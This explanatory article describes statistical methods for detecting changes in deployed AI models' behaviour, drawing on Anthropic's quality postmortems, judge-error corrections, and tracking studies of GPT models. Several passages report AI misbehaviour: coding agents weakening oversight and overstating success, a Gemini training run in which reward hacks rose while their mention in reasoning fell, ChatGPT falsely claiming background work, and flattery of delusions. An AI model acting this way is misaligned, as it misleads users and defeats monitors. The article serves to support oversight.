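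If the update reached everyone at once, an auditor can use an interrupted time series. The auditor fits the trend before the update, extends it past that date and compares it with what happened. Suppose the refusal rate was already rising by 0.02 points a day, and its average for the two weeks after the update is 0.4 points above its average for the two weeks before. The existing trend accounts for 0.28 points, which leaves 0.12 for the update. The method assumes that the old trend would have continued and that nothing else changed on the same day.

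A product that didn't receive the update can help with the second assumption. Difference-in-differences subtracts its change from the change in the updated product:

| | Week before | Week after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat product, updated | 2.0% | 2.6% | +0.6 |
| Programming interface, not updated | 1.5% | 1.8% | +0.3 |
| Difference | | | +0.3 |

With 70,000 judged conversations in each cell, the 0.3-point estimate has a standard error of about 0.1 points. It depends on the assumption that, without the update, both products would have changed by the same amount. If they would have changed by the same proportion, the chat rate would have risen to 2.4% anyway, and the update's effect would be 0.2 points. Data from earlier weeks can show whether the two rates used to move together, but not whether some users switched products that month, as coding users of Claude were doing in the winter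 of 2025–26.

An operator can also test a suspected change by running the same prompts with and without it. This comes closest to settling the cause when the fault appears in the test set-up. A fault that occurs only on certain servers, or only after an hour's pause, may not appear there.

### Three overlapping faults in August 2025

Anthropic had to sort out several causes at once in the summer of 2025, when users complained that Claude's answers had got worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, from 17 September 2025, traces the trouble to faults in the systems that ran the models:

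| Fault | Began | What it did | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routing | 5 August | Sent some Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for much longer inputs | Fix deployed from 4 September |
| Corrupted output | 25 August | Put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, or obvious errors into code | Rolled back 2 September |
| Faulty word selection | 25 or 26 August | Sometimes dropped the most probable next word | Rolled back 4 September for Haiku 3.5, 12 September for Opus 3 |

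The routing fault at first affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. A routine load-balancing change on 29 August sent more requests to the wrong servers, and the share reached 16% in the worst hour of 31 August. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message sent to the wrong server type. Routing was "sticky", so if one of a user's requests went to the wrong server, the next was likely to go there too. On Amazon's cloud service, the share of Sonnet 4 requests affected never exceeded 0.18%.

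In early August, Anthropic could not distinguish the complaints from ordinary variation in feedback. It opened an investigation late that month. Negative reports jumped on 29 August, but staff didn't immediately connect them with the load change, which looked routine. *Model output quality* (2025), the company's public incident record, described two faults on 9 September, and the postmortem eight days later described three.

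The company's own postmortem gives two dates, 25 and 26 August, for the deployment that caused the word-selection fault. An auditor who tests a "known" date should therefore allow for a day's error.

Anthropic gives several reasons why its checks missed the faults. Its evaluations were noisy, and Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so a damaged answer could still pass. The symptoms differed between platforms, which made the reports look like random deterioration. Privacy rules also restricted engineers' access to conversations, especially those users had not submitted as feedback, so the engineers often couldn't examine the failures they needed to reproduce.

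The evidence for each cause varied in strength. For the word-selection fault, engineers built a small program that reproduced the error, and Anthropic confirmed the effect on Haiku 3.5. For Opus 3, Anthropic relied on user reports consistent with the fault. The engineers couldn't reproduce it on Sonnet 4, but rolled the code back as a precaution. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next, so a few failed attempts to reproduce the fault were only weak evidence that it was absent.

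The fault also shows that an auditor can trace a change to a deployment without finding the defective code. In December 2024 engineers had added a workaround for a related problem. They removed it in the August deployment because they believed they had fixed the root cause, and its removal exposed an older bug in the compiler, the program that translates code for the chips. A change-point analysis would correctly have dated the change to late August, but an auditor who read only the newly added code could still have missed the bug.

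### How a small affected share hides a large effect

Anthropic published no failure rates, so suppose the routing fault raised the failure rate from 2% to 10% on the requests it affected. A monitor of all Sonnet 4 traffic would measure a smaller increase, because it would also count the unaffected requests. The table uses the formula for the detection delay, with one false alarm per million records and 10,000 labels a day.

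| Share of requests affected | Overall failure rate | Judged records needed | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8% | 2.06% | 1.3 million | 134 days |
| 16% | 3.28% | 3,900 | 9 hours |

The fault stayed near 0.8% for only 24 days before the load change, so this monitor would almost certainly have missed it during that time. The operator would have had to label about 56,000 conversations a day to detect it within those 24 days.

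An auditor can directly compare requests that went to the wrong servers with those that didn't only if the log records which server handled each request. About 135 judged requests from each group are enough for an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 2% and 10% with a 5% test. The requests should come from different users because the routing was sticky. The auditor should also compare short requests with short ones, since the long-input servers were built for a different kind of work.

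Most of this advantage comes from the routing record, and little from hindsight. A live monitor with the same record could have run 30 separate CUSUMs for different groups of requests. Even with a higher threshold to allow for 30 monitors, the one for short requests on long-input servers would need about 200 judged records to raise an alarm, which at 80 a day would take under three days. But the operator would have had to think of that split beforehand. An auditor can choose it after the complaints arrive, and then has to confirm it on fresh records.

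### Three product changes in spring 2026

Complaints about Claude Code grew through March and April 2026. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, from 23 April, again found three causes, this time in the product around the model:

| Change | In force | Requests affected |
|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | 4 March to 7 April | Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, unless the user chose another setting |
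| Deletion of earlier reasoning, with a bug | 26 March to 10 April | Sessions on the same two models that had been idle for over an hour |
| A system-prompt line limiting the length of messages | 16 to 20 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 |

Anthropic lowered the effort setting deliberately, because users had complained of long waits and internal tests showed slightly worse results with much less delay for most tasks. It later called this the wrong tradeoff. The second change was supposed to clear old reasoning once, when a user returned to an idle session, but it cleared the reasoning again on every later turn. Claude therefore kept working with less and less memory of why it had made its earlier choices.

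The changes affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a broad, inconsistent decline. A single change point fitted to the average of all Claude Code sessions would have described this decline poorly. An auditor would have done better to date changes separately for new and resumed sessions, for each model and for each effort setting.

The deletion bug got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of tests and the staff's own use of the product. It appeared only in stale sessions, and two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce, one by hiding it in most command-line sessions. Finding and confirming the cause took more than a week. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* adds that employees were using different builds from the public. Anthropic has since promised that more employees will use the exact public version.

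The length limit had passed several weeks of internal testing. The investigators then ran ablations, removing lines from the system prompt one at a time and repeating a wider set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic withdrew the limit. If a model passes 70% of tasks and the drop is three percentage points, an 80% chance of detecting it requires about 3,800 tasks for each version of the prompt. Running the same tasks under both versions reduces that number, but the drop would still often go undetected in a suite of a few hundred.

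This ablation is the best causal evidence in either postmortem, because only the prompt differed between the runs. Anthropic's API, which none of the three changes touched, was a useful comparison group for the product as a whole. The company says it could immediately confirm that the API was unaffected, which ruled out the model and the servers that ran it as causes. It published no before-and-after rates for the two products, so outsiders can't repeat the comparison.

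### An outside analysis of Claude Code logs

Weeks before that postmortem, a user's logs became the centre of a public argument. In early April the user complained on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, that Claude had regressed. PC Gamer's *AMD's senior director of AI thinks 'Claude has regressed'* linked the account to Stella Laurenzo, who holds that post at the chip company. Claude produced the underlying analysis, *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* (benvanik, 2026), from the team's data. The analysis covers 6,852 session files and 234,760 tool calls from 30 January to 1 April.

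The most informative measure is the number of files the agent read for each one it edited, which fell from 6.6 in the period up to 12 February to 2.0 in mid-March. Over the same period, edits to files that the agent hadn't recently read rose from 6% to 34% of all edits. Between 5 and 12 March, Anthropic rolled out a change that hid the model's reasoning. The analysis links the decline to this change and treats 8 March as the turning point.

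bcherny, the account of Boris Cherny on the Claude Code team, replied that the change only affected the display. A log without visible reasoning could therefore make it look as if the model had stopped reasoning. Cherny pointed instead to two other changes: on 9 February, with the launch of Opus 4.6, the model began deciding for itself how long to think, and on 3 March (4 March in the postmortem) the default effort fell to medium.

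The weekly figures help to choose between these explanations:

| Week beginning | 2 Feb | 9 Feb | 16 Feb | 23 Feb | 2 Mar | 9 Mar | 16 Mar | 23 Mar | 30 Mar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Files read per edit | 6.3 | 5.2 | 2.8 | 3.2 | 2.5 | 2.2 | 1.7 | 2.0 | 1.6 |

The ratio had halved before March, so neither the hidden reasoning nor the lower default effort can explain that part of the fall. Fitting a single change point to these nine figures places it between the weeks of 9 and 16 February, soon after the launch of Opus 4.6. On a logarithmic scale, though, a steady decline fits better than any single jump, which would mean the change has no single date.

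The team also went from running one to three sessions at a time in February to running five to ten or more, across ten projects, in early March. A different mix of tasks could affect how much reading an edit needs, and the analysis has no comparison group to separate this effect from a change in Claude.

A script that caught phrases such as "should I continue?" fired 173 times in 17 days after 8 March and never before. This is the audit's most striking number, but it is also the weakest evidence, because the team built the script from the failures of the bad period, adding each phrase after an incident in which Claude tried to stop too early. A fair test would need phrases chosen in advance or a later set of sessions.

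The explanation soon changed again when bcherny reported reading five transcripts that a user had submitted. Every request had used high effort, which ruled out the default setting as the cause in those sessions. The turns in which Claude had invented facts contained no reasoning, while turns with deep reasoning were correct. Comparing turns within a session holds the user and project fixed. However, the user had picked these sessions because they went wrong, so they can suggest a mechanism but can't show how common it was.

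The April postmortem doesn't list this problem among its three causes. *Thinking Depth Regression* (2026), a blog post that had relied on it, concluded afterwards that outsiders' measurements had held up better than their explanations. InfoQ judged that the reported symptoms closely matched Anthropic's three causes, but the decline in reading began in February, before the earliest of the three changes on 4 March.

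Users could instead choose a setting that gave the model a fixed reasoning budget. One user reported no invented facts in the 20 hours after switching to it, while another, replying to Cherny, still got poor results. A team that runs dozens of sessions a day could have turned the setting on or off at random for each session. If the true failure rates were 10% and 2%, about 135 sessions with the fixed budget and 135 without it would probably have been enough to show the difference.

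## How are rare behaviours counted when most records are unlabelled?

That trial would produce about 270 sessions, few enough for people to read and judge. An operator counting a behaviour across millions of conversations needs an automated judge, which makes mistakes. When the behaviour is rare, the judge's false alarms can easily outnumber the real cases.

### Correcting for an imperfect judge

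Two numbers describe how often a judge is wrong. Its sensitivity is the share of conversations with the behaviour that it flags. Its specificity is the share of conversations without the behaviour that it leaves unflagged. The flagged share combines real cases and false alarms:

flagged share = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true rate gives a correction that Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests:

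true rate = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose a judge with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 99.5% flags 1.0% of conversations. The true rate is then 0.005/0.795, or 0.63%. Out of 10,000 conversations, about 63 contain the behaviour. The judge flags 50 of these and misses 13, and it also flags 50 conversations that don't contain it. Half its flags are wrong, although it labels 99.4% of conversations correctly, the same share as a judge that never flags anything.

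If the judge's specificity falls to 99.2%, the flagged share rises to 1.3% even though the model has not changed. A CUSUM monitor tuned to a rise of that size would raise an alarm after about three days at 10,000 labels a day. Correcting the flagged share with the old specificity makes the false signal worse, because the estimated true rate then goes from 0.63% to 1.0%, an apparent rise of 60%.

The operator therefore has to know the specificity very precisely. Testing the judge on 1,000 conversations known to be harmless leaves a typical error of 0.28 percentage points in the corrected rate, nearly half of the rate itself. Reducing that to 0.05 points takes about 31,000 harmless conversations. Sensitivity matters much less here, because measuring it on 100 real cases adds an error of only 0.03 points.

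A judge's precision, the share of its flags that are right, depends on how common the behaviour is. A judge that is right in 98% of its flags on a test set where a fifth of the conversations contain the behaviour would be right less often on ordinary traffic, where the behaviour is rarer. Sheahan compared OpenAI's judges on a set in which problematic behaviour was more common than in production. That is a sensible way to rank judges, but their precision on live traffic would be lower.

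Human labels aren't perfect either. *MOSS* (Nesen, Kanmanth Reddy et al., 2026) describes a monitor at a large US retailer that uses a language model to judge product recommendations and search results. Two experts who labelled 498 recommendations agreed on 85% of them, and OpenAI's o3 agreed with each expert about equally often. In a separate review of 116 alerts, experts thought 98 were worth acting on, but only 65 met the strict definition of a bad recommendation. The judge's precision was 84% or 56%, depending on which of these the operator meant to count.

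Checking only the records that a model judge flags can't reveal the cases it missed. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* applied a model judge to 8,600 real coding sessions. In the public part of the data, it found severe cases of agents weakening oversight in 1.9% of sessions and of agents overstating their success in 1.8%. The researchers compared the judge with a small hand-labelled set, but they mostly checked for false alarms, using a second model to generate arguments against each severe flag. If every remaining flag is right but the process catches only 60% of severe cases, the true rate of severely weakened oversight would be about 3.2%.

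### Rescoring the archive with one judge

A live monitor's past labels come from whichever judge was running at the time. Nesen and colleagues measured how much changing a judge's prompt can affect its labels, using 421 recommendations, 18.3% of which people had labelled as bad. They kept the task descriptions but changed the scoring instructions and the answer format. With the new prompt, o3 flagged 20.3% of recommendations instead of 24.1%, and its sensitivity fell from 75% to 58%.

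The new prompt was written for o3 and worked poorly with other judges. The table gives each judge's AUC, which is the chance that it scores a randomly chosen bad recommendation as worse than a randomly chosen good one. Random guessing would give an AUC of 0.5.

| Judge | Original prompt | Prompt written for o3 |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 0.871 | 0.829 |
| GPT-5 | 0.836 | 0.528 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.856 | 0.668 |

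If the operator corrects o3's flagged share under each prompt with the error rates for that prompt, both estimates of the true rate are about 18%, as they must be when the error rates come from the same recommendations. Combining the new flagged share with the old error rates gives 12.3%, which would wrongly suggest that bad recommendations had fallen by a third, although only o3's prompt had changed.

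These figures come from a deliberate prompt change in retail, but Nesen and colleagues use them to argue that a provider's silent update to the judge model could do similar damage. Their system checks for such drift by comparing each run's flagged share with the past week's, and the past week's with the past month's. It issues a warning if the first comparison shows a rise of 15 percentage points or the second a rise of 10, so o3's drop of 3.8 points would not have triggered either check. They also recommend periodically rescoring a fixed set of examples, as Li's monitor does.

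If rescoring the whole log with one judge and one prompt costs too much, an auditor can rescore a random sample from each month. To link old monitor figures to new ones, the auditor can run the old and new judges on the same conversations. Suppose the old judge flags 100 of 10,000 conversations and the new one flags 130, with 90 flagged by both. The difference of 0.30 percentage points has a typical error of 0.07 points, because only the 50 conversations on which the judges disagree contribute to the error. Using a separate sample for each judge would roughly double the error.

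A monitor can't do this in advance for a judge that doesn't exist yet, but its operator can rescore recent records whenever the judge changes and restart the baseline from the new scores. The old judge has to remain available, which is easier to ensure if the operator holds the model's weights than if a provider may withdraw it.

Even a fixed judge can have different error rates for different requests. With the new prompt, o3 flagged only 32% of bad substitutes but about 72% of bad related items. If traffic moved from related items to substitutes, the flagged share could fall even if neither kind of recommendation improved. The auditor therefore needs new human labels from each period as well as a fixed judge.

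### Adding a small labelled sample

Prediction-powered inference, which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues proposed in 2023, combines the judge's labels on every record with human labels on a random sample:

estimate = judge's flagged share over all records + average of (human label − judge label) over the sample

The first term is precise but biased, and the second estimates and removes that bias. Unlike the Rogan-Gladen correction, this method measures the judge's errors on the log itself, so it needs no separate figures for sensitivity and specificity.

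Suppose the judge from the earlier example flags 1.0% of a million conversations, and people read 2,000 of them, chosen at random. On average, they find ten false alarms and two or three missed cases. The correction is about −0.37 percentage points, which brings the estimate to 0.63%, with a typical error of 0.18 points.

The 2,000 human labels alone would give an error of 0.18 points. The judge adds nothing here because its mistakes are about as common as the behaviour. A later refinement multiplies every judge label by a weight. The best weight in this example is about 0.5, because a flag is right about half the time. Using this weight lowers the error to 0.14 points.

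People can also label flagged conversations more often than unflagged ones. This is stratified sampling, and the estimate adds up the two groups:

true rate = flagged share × rate among flagged + unflagged share × rate among unflagged

The most efficient plan gives each group labels in proportion to its size times its standard deviation. In the example, about half the flagged conversations contain the behaviour, so their standard deviation is high, but they make up only 1% of the log. The rate among unflagged conversations is only 0.13%, but they make up the other 99%, so the best division of 2,000 labels is about 250 flagged and 1,750 unflagged.

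| Use of 2,000 human labels | Typical error, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Random sample, no judge | 0.18 |
| Random sample, judge's labels at full weight | 0.18 |
| Random sample, judge's labels at half weight | 0.14 |
| 250 flagged and 1,750 unflagged | 0.09 |

A purely random sample would need about 7,700 labels to match the last row. In this example, most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the unflagged conversations, so sending people only flagged ones, as most operators would be tempted to do, would leave most of it unresolved.

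The 1,750 unflagged conversations will contain about two missed cases on average, so one more or one fewer changes the estimate noticeably. If reviewers wrongly see the behaviour in one in 500 harmless conversations, that also adds 0.2 percentage points to the estimated rate.

A judge that gives scores instead of a yes or no can help find the cases it misses. Suppose 2% of all conversations score just below the threshold, and they contain four fifths of the missed cases. Sampling them as a third group reduces the typical error from 0.09 to 0.06 points with the same 2,000 labels. About 400 labels then go to flagged conversations, 350 to the group just below the threshold and 1,250 to the rest.

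### Stopping once the estimate is precise enough

An auditor may prefer to keep labelling until the interval is narrow enough and then stop. That requires a confidence sequence, whose guarantee holds at every look. *CELEUS* (2026) builds one for a fixed pool of N records with scores from a cheap judge. At each round it selects an unlabelled record with a chosen probability q, obtains its label and calculates

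(labels so far + judge's scores for the rest) / N + (new label − judge's score) / (N × q)

Here "labels so far" excludes the newest label, and "the rest" includes the record it belongs to. Dividing by q corrects for uneven sampling. A record with half the chance of selection counts twice as much when it is selected, so the correction is right on average. The method then bets against each possible rate, as in the betting game for a single rate. No record's chance of selection can be too small, because its correction would be very large.

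In experiments, *CELEUS* reached the target precision with 54% to 62% fewer labelled samples than the comparison methods. When it evaluated large models, using scores from surrogate models with 7 to 8 billion parameters reduced the number of labelled samples needed by 10% to 23% compared with a version without them.

Hsu and Shekhar (2026), in *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models*, are less encouraging about choosing records strategically. They used older models' results to predict which questions a new model would get right, and tried four rules for picking the next question. No rule was best on every simulated dataset, and picking at random was always competitive and sometimes best. They report no overall saving. Uneven selection makes some questions very unlikely to come up, so the bettor has to make smaller bets and the interval narrows more slowly. The predictions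 were also less useful when the new model differed a lot from the older ones.

Both studies used pools of evaluation questions, so their savings may not carry over to deployment logs. Uneven sampling helps more when a judge can separate a small group with a 50% rate from a large group with a 0.13% rate. The *CELEUS* method suits a stored log, which is a fixed pool, better than a live log that keeps growing.

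The size of the pool also limits how precisely the rate of a rare behaviour can be estimated. To go from the rate in the pool to the model's underlying rate, *CELEUS* adds a margin that depends on N, the number of records in the pool, and not on the number of labels. With a million records and a 1% allowance for error, the margin is 0.16 percentage points on either side. That hardly matters for a model's exam score, but it is about a quarter of a 0.63% rate. An auditor who only wants to know what happened in the log can leave the margin out.

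### When nobody finds a case

Suppose people read the 1,250 conversations with the lowest scores and find no cases at all. If the rate in that group were p, the chance of finding none in n conversations would be

(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−pn)

If the behaviour occurs at rate p in the group, the chance of finding no cases in a random sample of n records falls below 5% once pn exceeds about 3. A sample with no cases therefore implies, with 95% confidence, that the group's rate is at most about 3/n, which here is 0.24%. Because the group makes up 97% of the log, it could still add up to 0.23 percentage points to the overall rate.

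The bound also holds for an operator who checks it every day, as long as no case has appeared. A bettor who starts with $1 and repeatedly bets all her money that the next record is not a case multiplies it by 1/(1 − p) each time she wins, and reaches $20 after about 3/p records without a case.

If a judge did the reading, the bound has to allow for missed cases:

upper bound = 3 / (n × sensitivity)

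In March 2026 OpenAI reported that its monitor of internal coding agents had raised no alerts at the highest severity level in real use. OpenAI intended that level for rare and serious behaviour such as coherent scheming. *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026) reports that the monitor had run for five months and covered tens of millions of trajectories, or complete agent runs. The table uses ten million for n, the number of runs, as a cautious reading of "tens of millions", and treats runs as independent.

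| Share of such cases the monitor catches | Upper bound on the underlying rate, per 10 million runs | Most cases the log could contain |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 3 | 0 |
| 80% | 3.7 | 1 |
| 10% | 30 | 28 |
| 1% | 300 | 298 |

The figures in the last column don't depend on the size of the log, as long as it is large enough to hold that many cases. If the monitor catches 10% of cases, the chance that it misses all 28 is just over 5%, however many harmless runs the log also contains. The size of OpenAI's log therefore limits how common such behaviour could have been, but the number of cases that could have gone unnoticed depends only on the monitor's sensitivity.

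OpenAI said it could not yet confidently measure how often the monitor missed cases in open-ended real traffic. Its evidence that the monitor worked was that the monitor had flagged every interaction employees reported separately and had scored perfectly in a test where an agent tried to sabotage code. But employees can report only what they notice, and OpenAI acknowledged that the sabotage test was easier than real deployment in several respects. Neither result shows how often the monitor would catch an agent that hides its aims.

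The bound is also an average over five months, during which OpenAI may have used several models. If traffic was steady, the bound for the last month alone is five times as high. The bound also doesn't apply to the small share of traffic that the monitor didn't cover.

About 1,000 conversations triggered moderate-severity alerts. Many came from OpenAI's own red-teaming, in which staff deliberately try to provoke bad behaviour. An operator has to leave such tests out of a count of natural cases, but can use them to measure the monitor's sensitivity. If an operator plants 60 cases and the monitor catches them all, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 5% on the share of similar cases it misses.

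*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) adds loopholes to coding tasks so that software can detect, without human labels, when an agent exploits one. An operator could run a judge over the published records of those agents and count how many exploits it misses.

### Labels that arrive late

Some evidence about a conversation appears only after the judge first reads it. In one of Sheahan's cases, ChatGPT wrote that it would work on a task in the background, which it couldn't do. The user waited for hours and asked several times for the result before the model corrected the claim. In another, the model ended eight messages in a row with a request for permission to continue, and these requests were a problem only because they were repeated.

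The link Sheahan found between worsening mood and breaches of OpenAI's rules helps in finding problems but is of little help in counting them. Suppose mood worsens in 10% of conversations, and the breach rate is 2% in those and 1% in the rest. A reviewer who reads only the conversations where mood worsens finds twice as many breaches per hour as one who reads only the rest, but misses 82% of all breaches. Stratifying a sample by mood would reduce the number of labels needed for a given precision by only about 1%.

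Other labels, such as user complaints, may arrive days after the conversation. The newest days in the log then always seem to have the fewest problems. Epidemiologists have the same difficulty with cases that doctors report long after diagnosis, and they correct for it by nowcasting, which estimates how many reports about recent days are still to come. The simplest version is

expected final count = reports so far / share of reports that normally arrive by now

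Suppose 40% of complaints arrive on the day of the conversation, 60% by the next day, 75% by the day after and 85% by the day after that. On the evening of 13 March the operator has these figures:

| Day of conversation | Complaints so far | Share expected by now | Expected final count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 March | 85 | 85% | 100 |
| 11 March | 75 | 75% | 100 |
| 12 March | 60 | 60% | 100 |
| 13 March | 60 | 40% | 150 |

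Complaints appear to be falling in the raw counts, but in the corrected counts they appear to jump on 13 March. The estimate of 150 has a typical error of about 15, which shrinks as more complaints come in. A nowcast is therefore a filtering estimate that becomes a smoothing estimate over the following days.

The operator has to learn the normal delays from the log, and can do so by comparing counts step by step, using only days old enough for each step. Averaging the delays of all complaints received so far would make delays look too short, because any complaint already received about yesterday's conversations must have come quickly. In the example, counts normally grow by a factor of 1.5 from the first evening to the second and by 1.25 from the second to the third. Multiplying the factors for all the steps gives the total growth still to come.

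Nowcasting assumes that the distribution of delays stays the same over time. If the operator had added a prominent complaint button on 13 March, and 60% of complaints now arrived on the same day, the expected final count would still be 100. An analyst can't tell from the first evening's figures whether there are more complaints or they are just arriving sooner.

Reports from outside the company take even longer to arrive and are harder to turn into a rate. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* lists 3,607 incidents that users described on public sites, and a language model sorted them by type and severity. According to the site, these are reports and not verified events. Its monthly chart omits the unfinished current month, which avoids the most obvious distortion, but people may still post about incidents from earlier months. Because the chart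 shows the share of incidents at each level of severity, late posts distort it only if people report severe incidents sooner or later than mild ones. The collection can't be used to calculate a behaviour rate, because nobody knows how many uses of AI agents the reports came from.

An operator who can match user complaints to logged conversations can use the complaints to check the judge. Suppose reviewers confirm 500 of the judge's flags and 80 complaints, and 40 conversations are in both groups. The judge flagged half of the cases that users reported. If it also flagged half of the rest, there were about 1,000 cases in all. The one-half figure probably overstates the judge's sensitivity, since blatant cases are more likely both to draw complaints and to be flagged.

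### When the model stops mentioning what it does

A judge can also lose sensitivity because the model has changed. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), gives an example involving reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score by a shortcut instead of doing the task as intended. Google analysed a small training run, not part of any production model, that had put pressure on what the model wrote in its reasoning.

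During training, features of the model's solutions associated with reward hacking became 26% more common, while hacking-related wording became 61% less common. The share of its reward hacks that the model left unmentioned rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% by the end. This is a share of the hacks, not of all tasks, so it doesn't measure how often the model hacked.

A judge that reads only the reasoning and catches every hack mentioned there would have had a sensitivity of 88.8% at the start and 63.6% at the end. If the number of hacks rose by 26%, from 100 to 126, the judge's count would have fallen from 89 to 80. An operator who assumed constant sensitivity would report that reward hacking had fallen by 10%. A simple count of suspicious words would have fallen by 61%.

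In a comparable run after Google had hidden the reasoning, the model mentioned hacks about as often at the end as at the start. This supports the view that pressure on the reasoning caused the change, but it compares only two runs. It also concerns training, so it can't show how quickly a judge's sensitivity changes between released models.

Rescoring the archive with one judge would not correct this error, because the error comes from the model's reasoning becoming less informative while the judge stays the same. The operator needs to find hacks without relying on the reasoning, for example through human review of the code or a second judge that sees only the agent's actions. About 50 hacks found this way from each version of the model would probably be enough to reveal a fall in the judge's sensitivity from 89% to 64%.

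## How can outsiders track a model whose logs they cannot see?

Users, researchers and most regulators can't read an operator's log, but they can build their own. They write a set of prompts, send it to the model every day or month under the same settings, and store the dated answers. Because the prompts stay the same, changes in the traffic mix can't affect the results. If one judge scores all the answers, any lasting change in the scores must come from the model or the software around it.

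Write a(i) for the chance that the old version shows some behaviour on prompt i, and b(i) for the chance that the new version does. With m prompts, the outsider estimates the average change

( b(1) − a(1) + b(2) − a(2) + … + b(m) − a(m) ) / m

The rate of a behaviour in real use depends on how often users send each kind of prompt, which outsiders don't know. A model that refuses 95 out of 100 deliberately sensitive test questions might refuse only 1% of its users' requests. The two rates can even move in opposite directions, for example if an update makes the model stricter about weapons but more relaxed about medicine, and most of the test questions are about weapons.

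### GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in 2023

In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which OpenAI then offered at the same time through its API. They gave both versions of each model the same questions, with randomness set low.

| Task | Questions | GPT-4, March → June | GPT-3.5, March → June |
|---|---|---|---|
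| Prime or composite number, correct | 1,000 | 84.0% → 51.1% | 49.6% → 76.2% |
| Sensitive questions, answered directly | 100 | 21% → 5% | 2% → 8% |
| Code that ran exactly as delivered | 50 | 52% → 10% | 22% → 2% |
| The same code with extra text removed | 50 | 52% → 70% | 46% → 48% |

Some of these samples are small. The rise from 2% to 8% in GPT-3.5's answers to sensitive questions is a difference of six questions, which is close to what chance could produce. Averages can also hide changes. On a US medical exam, GPT-4's accuracy fell only from 86.6% to 82.4%, but 12.2% of its answers changed, with the June version correcting some old errors and making new ones.

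Many readers took the first version of the study, from July 2023, as proof that GPT-4 had become less capable. Narayanan and Kapoor (2023), in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, replied that it showed a change in behaviour (what a model does with a particular prompt), not a loss of capability (what it can do). The June version had put formatting marks around its code, so the code failed to run even when correct. Chen and colleagues later rescored the code without the extra text and found that GPT-4 had improved. Still, the prompt had asked for code only, so the change would have broken any program that ran GPT-4's output automatically.

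The dispute over prime numbers is harder to settle. The first version of the study used only primes, so a model that always answered "prime" would have got a perfect score. Narayanan and Kapoor tested both versions of GPT-4 on 500 composite numbers and found that the March version nearly always called them prime, while the June version nearly always called them composite. They concluded that both versions were guessing. Chen and colleagues then added 500 composites to their own test, and the March version scored 84% on the mixture, far above the 50% it would have got by always giving the same answer.

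The choice of composites probably explains the difference. Narayanan and Kapoor excluded numbers with a factor below 30, which left only about 5% of the composites in their range. Chen and colleagues drew from all composites, most of which are easy to recognise because they are even or have another small factor. The March version could therefore have recognised the easy ones and answered "prime" for the rest. A shortcut that checked only for factors below 30 would score about 97% on the mixture, so a score of 84% doesn't show that the model could test whether a number is prime.

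### The noise floor

A language model can answer the same question differently when asked twice, so some answers will change even without an update. The noise floor is the rate at which answers differ between two runs of the same version. Chen and colleagues measured it on 1,506 multiple-choice opinion questions. Answers differed on 2.8% of questions between two runs of the March version of GPT-3.5, and on 7.0% between two runs of the June version. Between the March and June versions, answers differed on 27% of questions.

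To measure how far the versions differ, take the disagreement between them, D, and subtract the average of the two noise floors, F₁ and F₂:

D − (F₁ + F₂)/2

For GPT-3.5 this gives 27 − 4.9, or about 22 percentage points. On a question with two possible answers, if the old version gives the first answer with probability p and the new version gives it with probability p′, the result is exactly (p − p′)², which is zero only if the two probabilities are equal.

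The outsider needs the noise floor of both versions, meaning how often each gives different answers to the same prompt. Suppose the old version answers "yes" half the time and "no" otherwise, while the new version always answers "yes". The two versions disagree 50% of the time, but the old version also disagrees with itself 50% of the time, so a comparison with its floor alone would show no change. The new version's floor is zero, so the average floor is 25%, and the disagreement between versions exceeds it by 25 points.

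If the floor averages 5%, a test at the 5% significance level needs roughly the following number of questions to have an 80% chance of detecting a change. The calculation treats the floor and the comparison as separate samples of the same size.

| Disagreement between versions | Questions needed |
|---|---|
| 27% | 40 |
| 10% | 430 |
| 7% | 2,200 |
| 6% | 8,200 |

An outsider interested in one prompt can instead run it repeatedly. If the model refuses it 20% of the time before an update and 40% afterwards, about 80 runs on each version are enough to detect the change. Garcia-Lorite and Merino compare two such sets of runs by their total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences in how often each answer appears. Two sets from an unchanged model will also differ by chance. With two equally likely answers and 100 runs in each set, the average distance is about 0.06.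 An answer with a 1% chance of appearing in each run will be missing from a set of 100 runs more than a third of the time.

### ChatGPT-5 in August and October 2025

Chen and colleagues compared versions that OpenAI had labelled with different dates, but an operator can also replace a model without changing its name. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) studied whether chatbots encourage delusional and conspiratorial thinking. Another language model played a trusting user in 20-turn conversations, each starting from one of 14 fixed prompts. Judges marked good behaviour, such as pushing back or suggesting outside help, and bad behaviour, such as flattery or treating a delusion as true.

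In early October 2025 the researchers ran these conversations on "gpt-5-chat-latest", an API name for the model then used in ChatGPT. They compared the results with stored mid-August results from a public benchmark that had used the same prompts and API name. In August the model had shown roughly ten times as much bad behaviour as good, but by October that ratio had roughly reversed.

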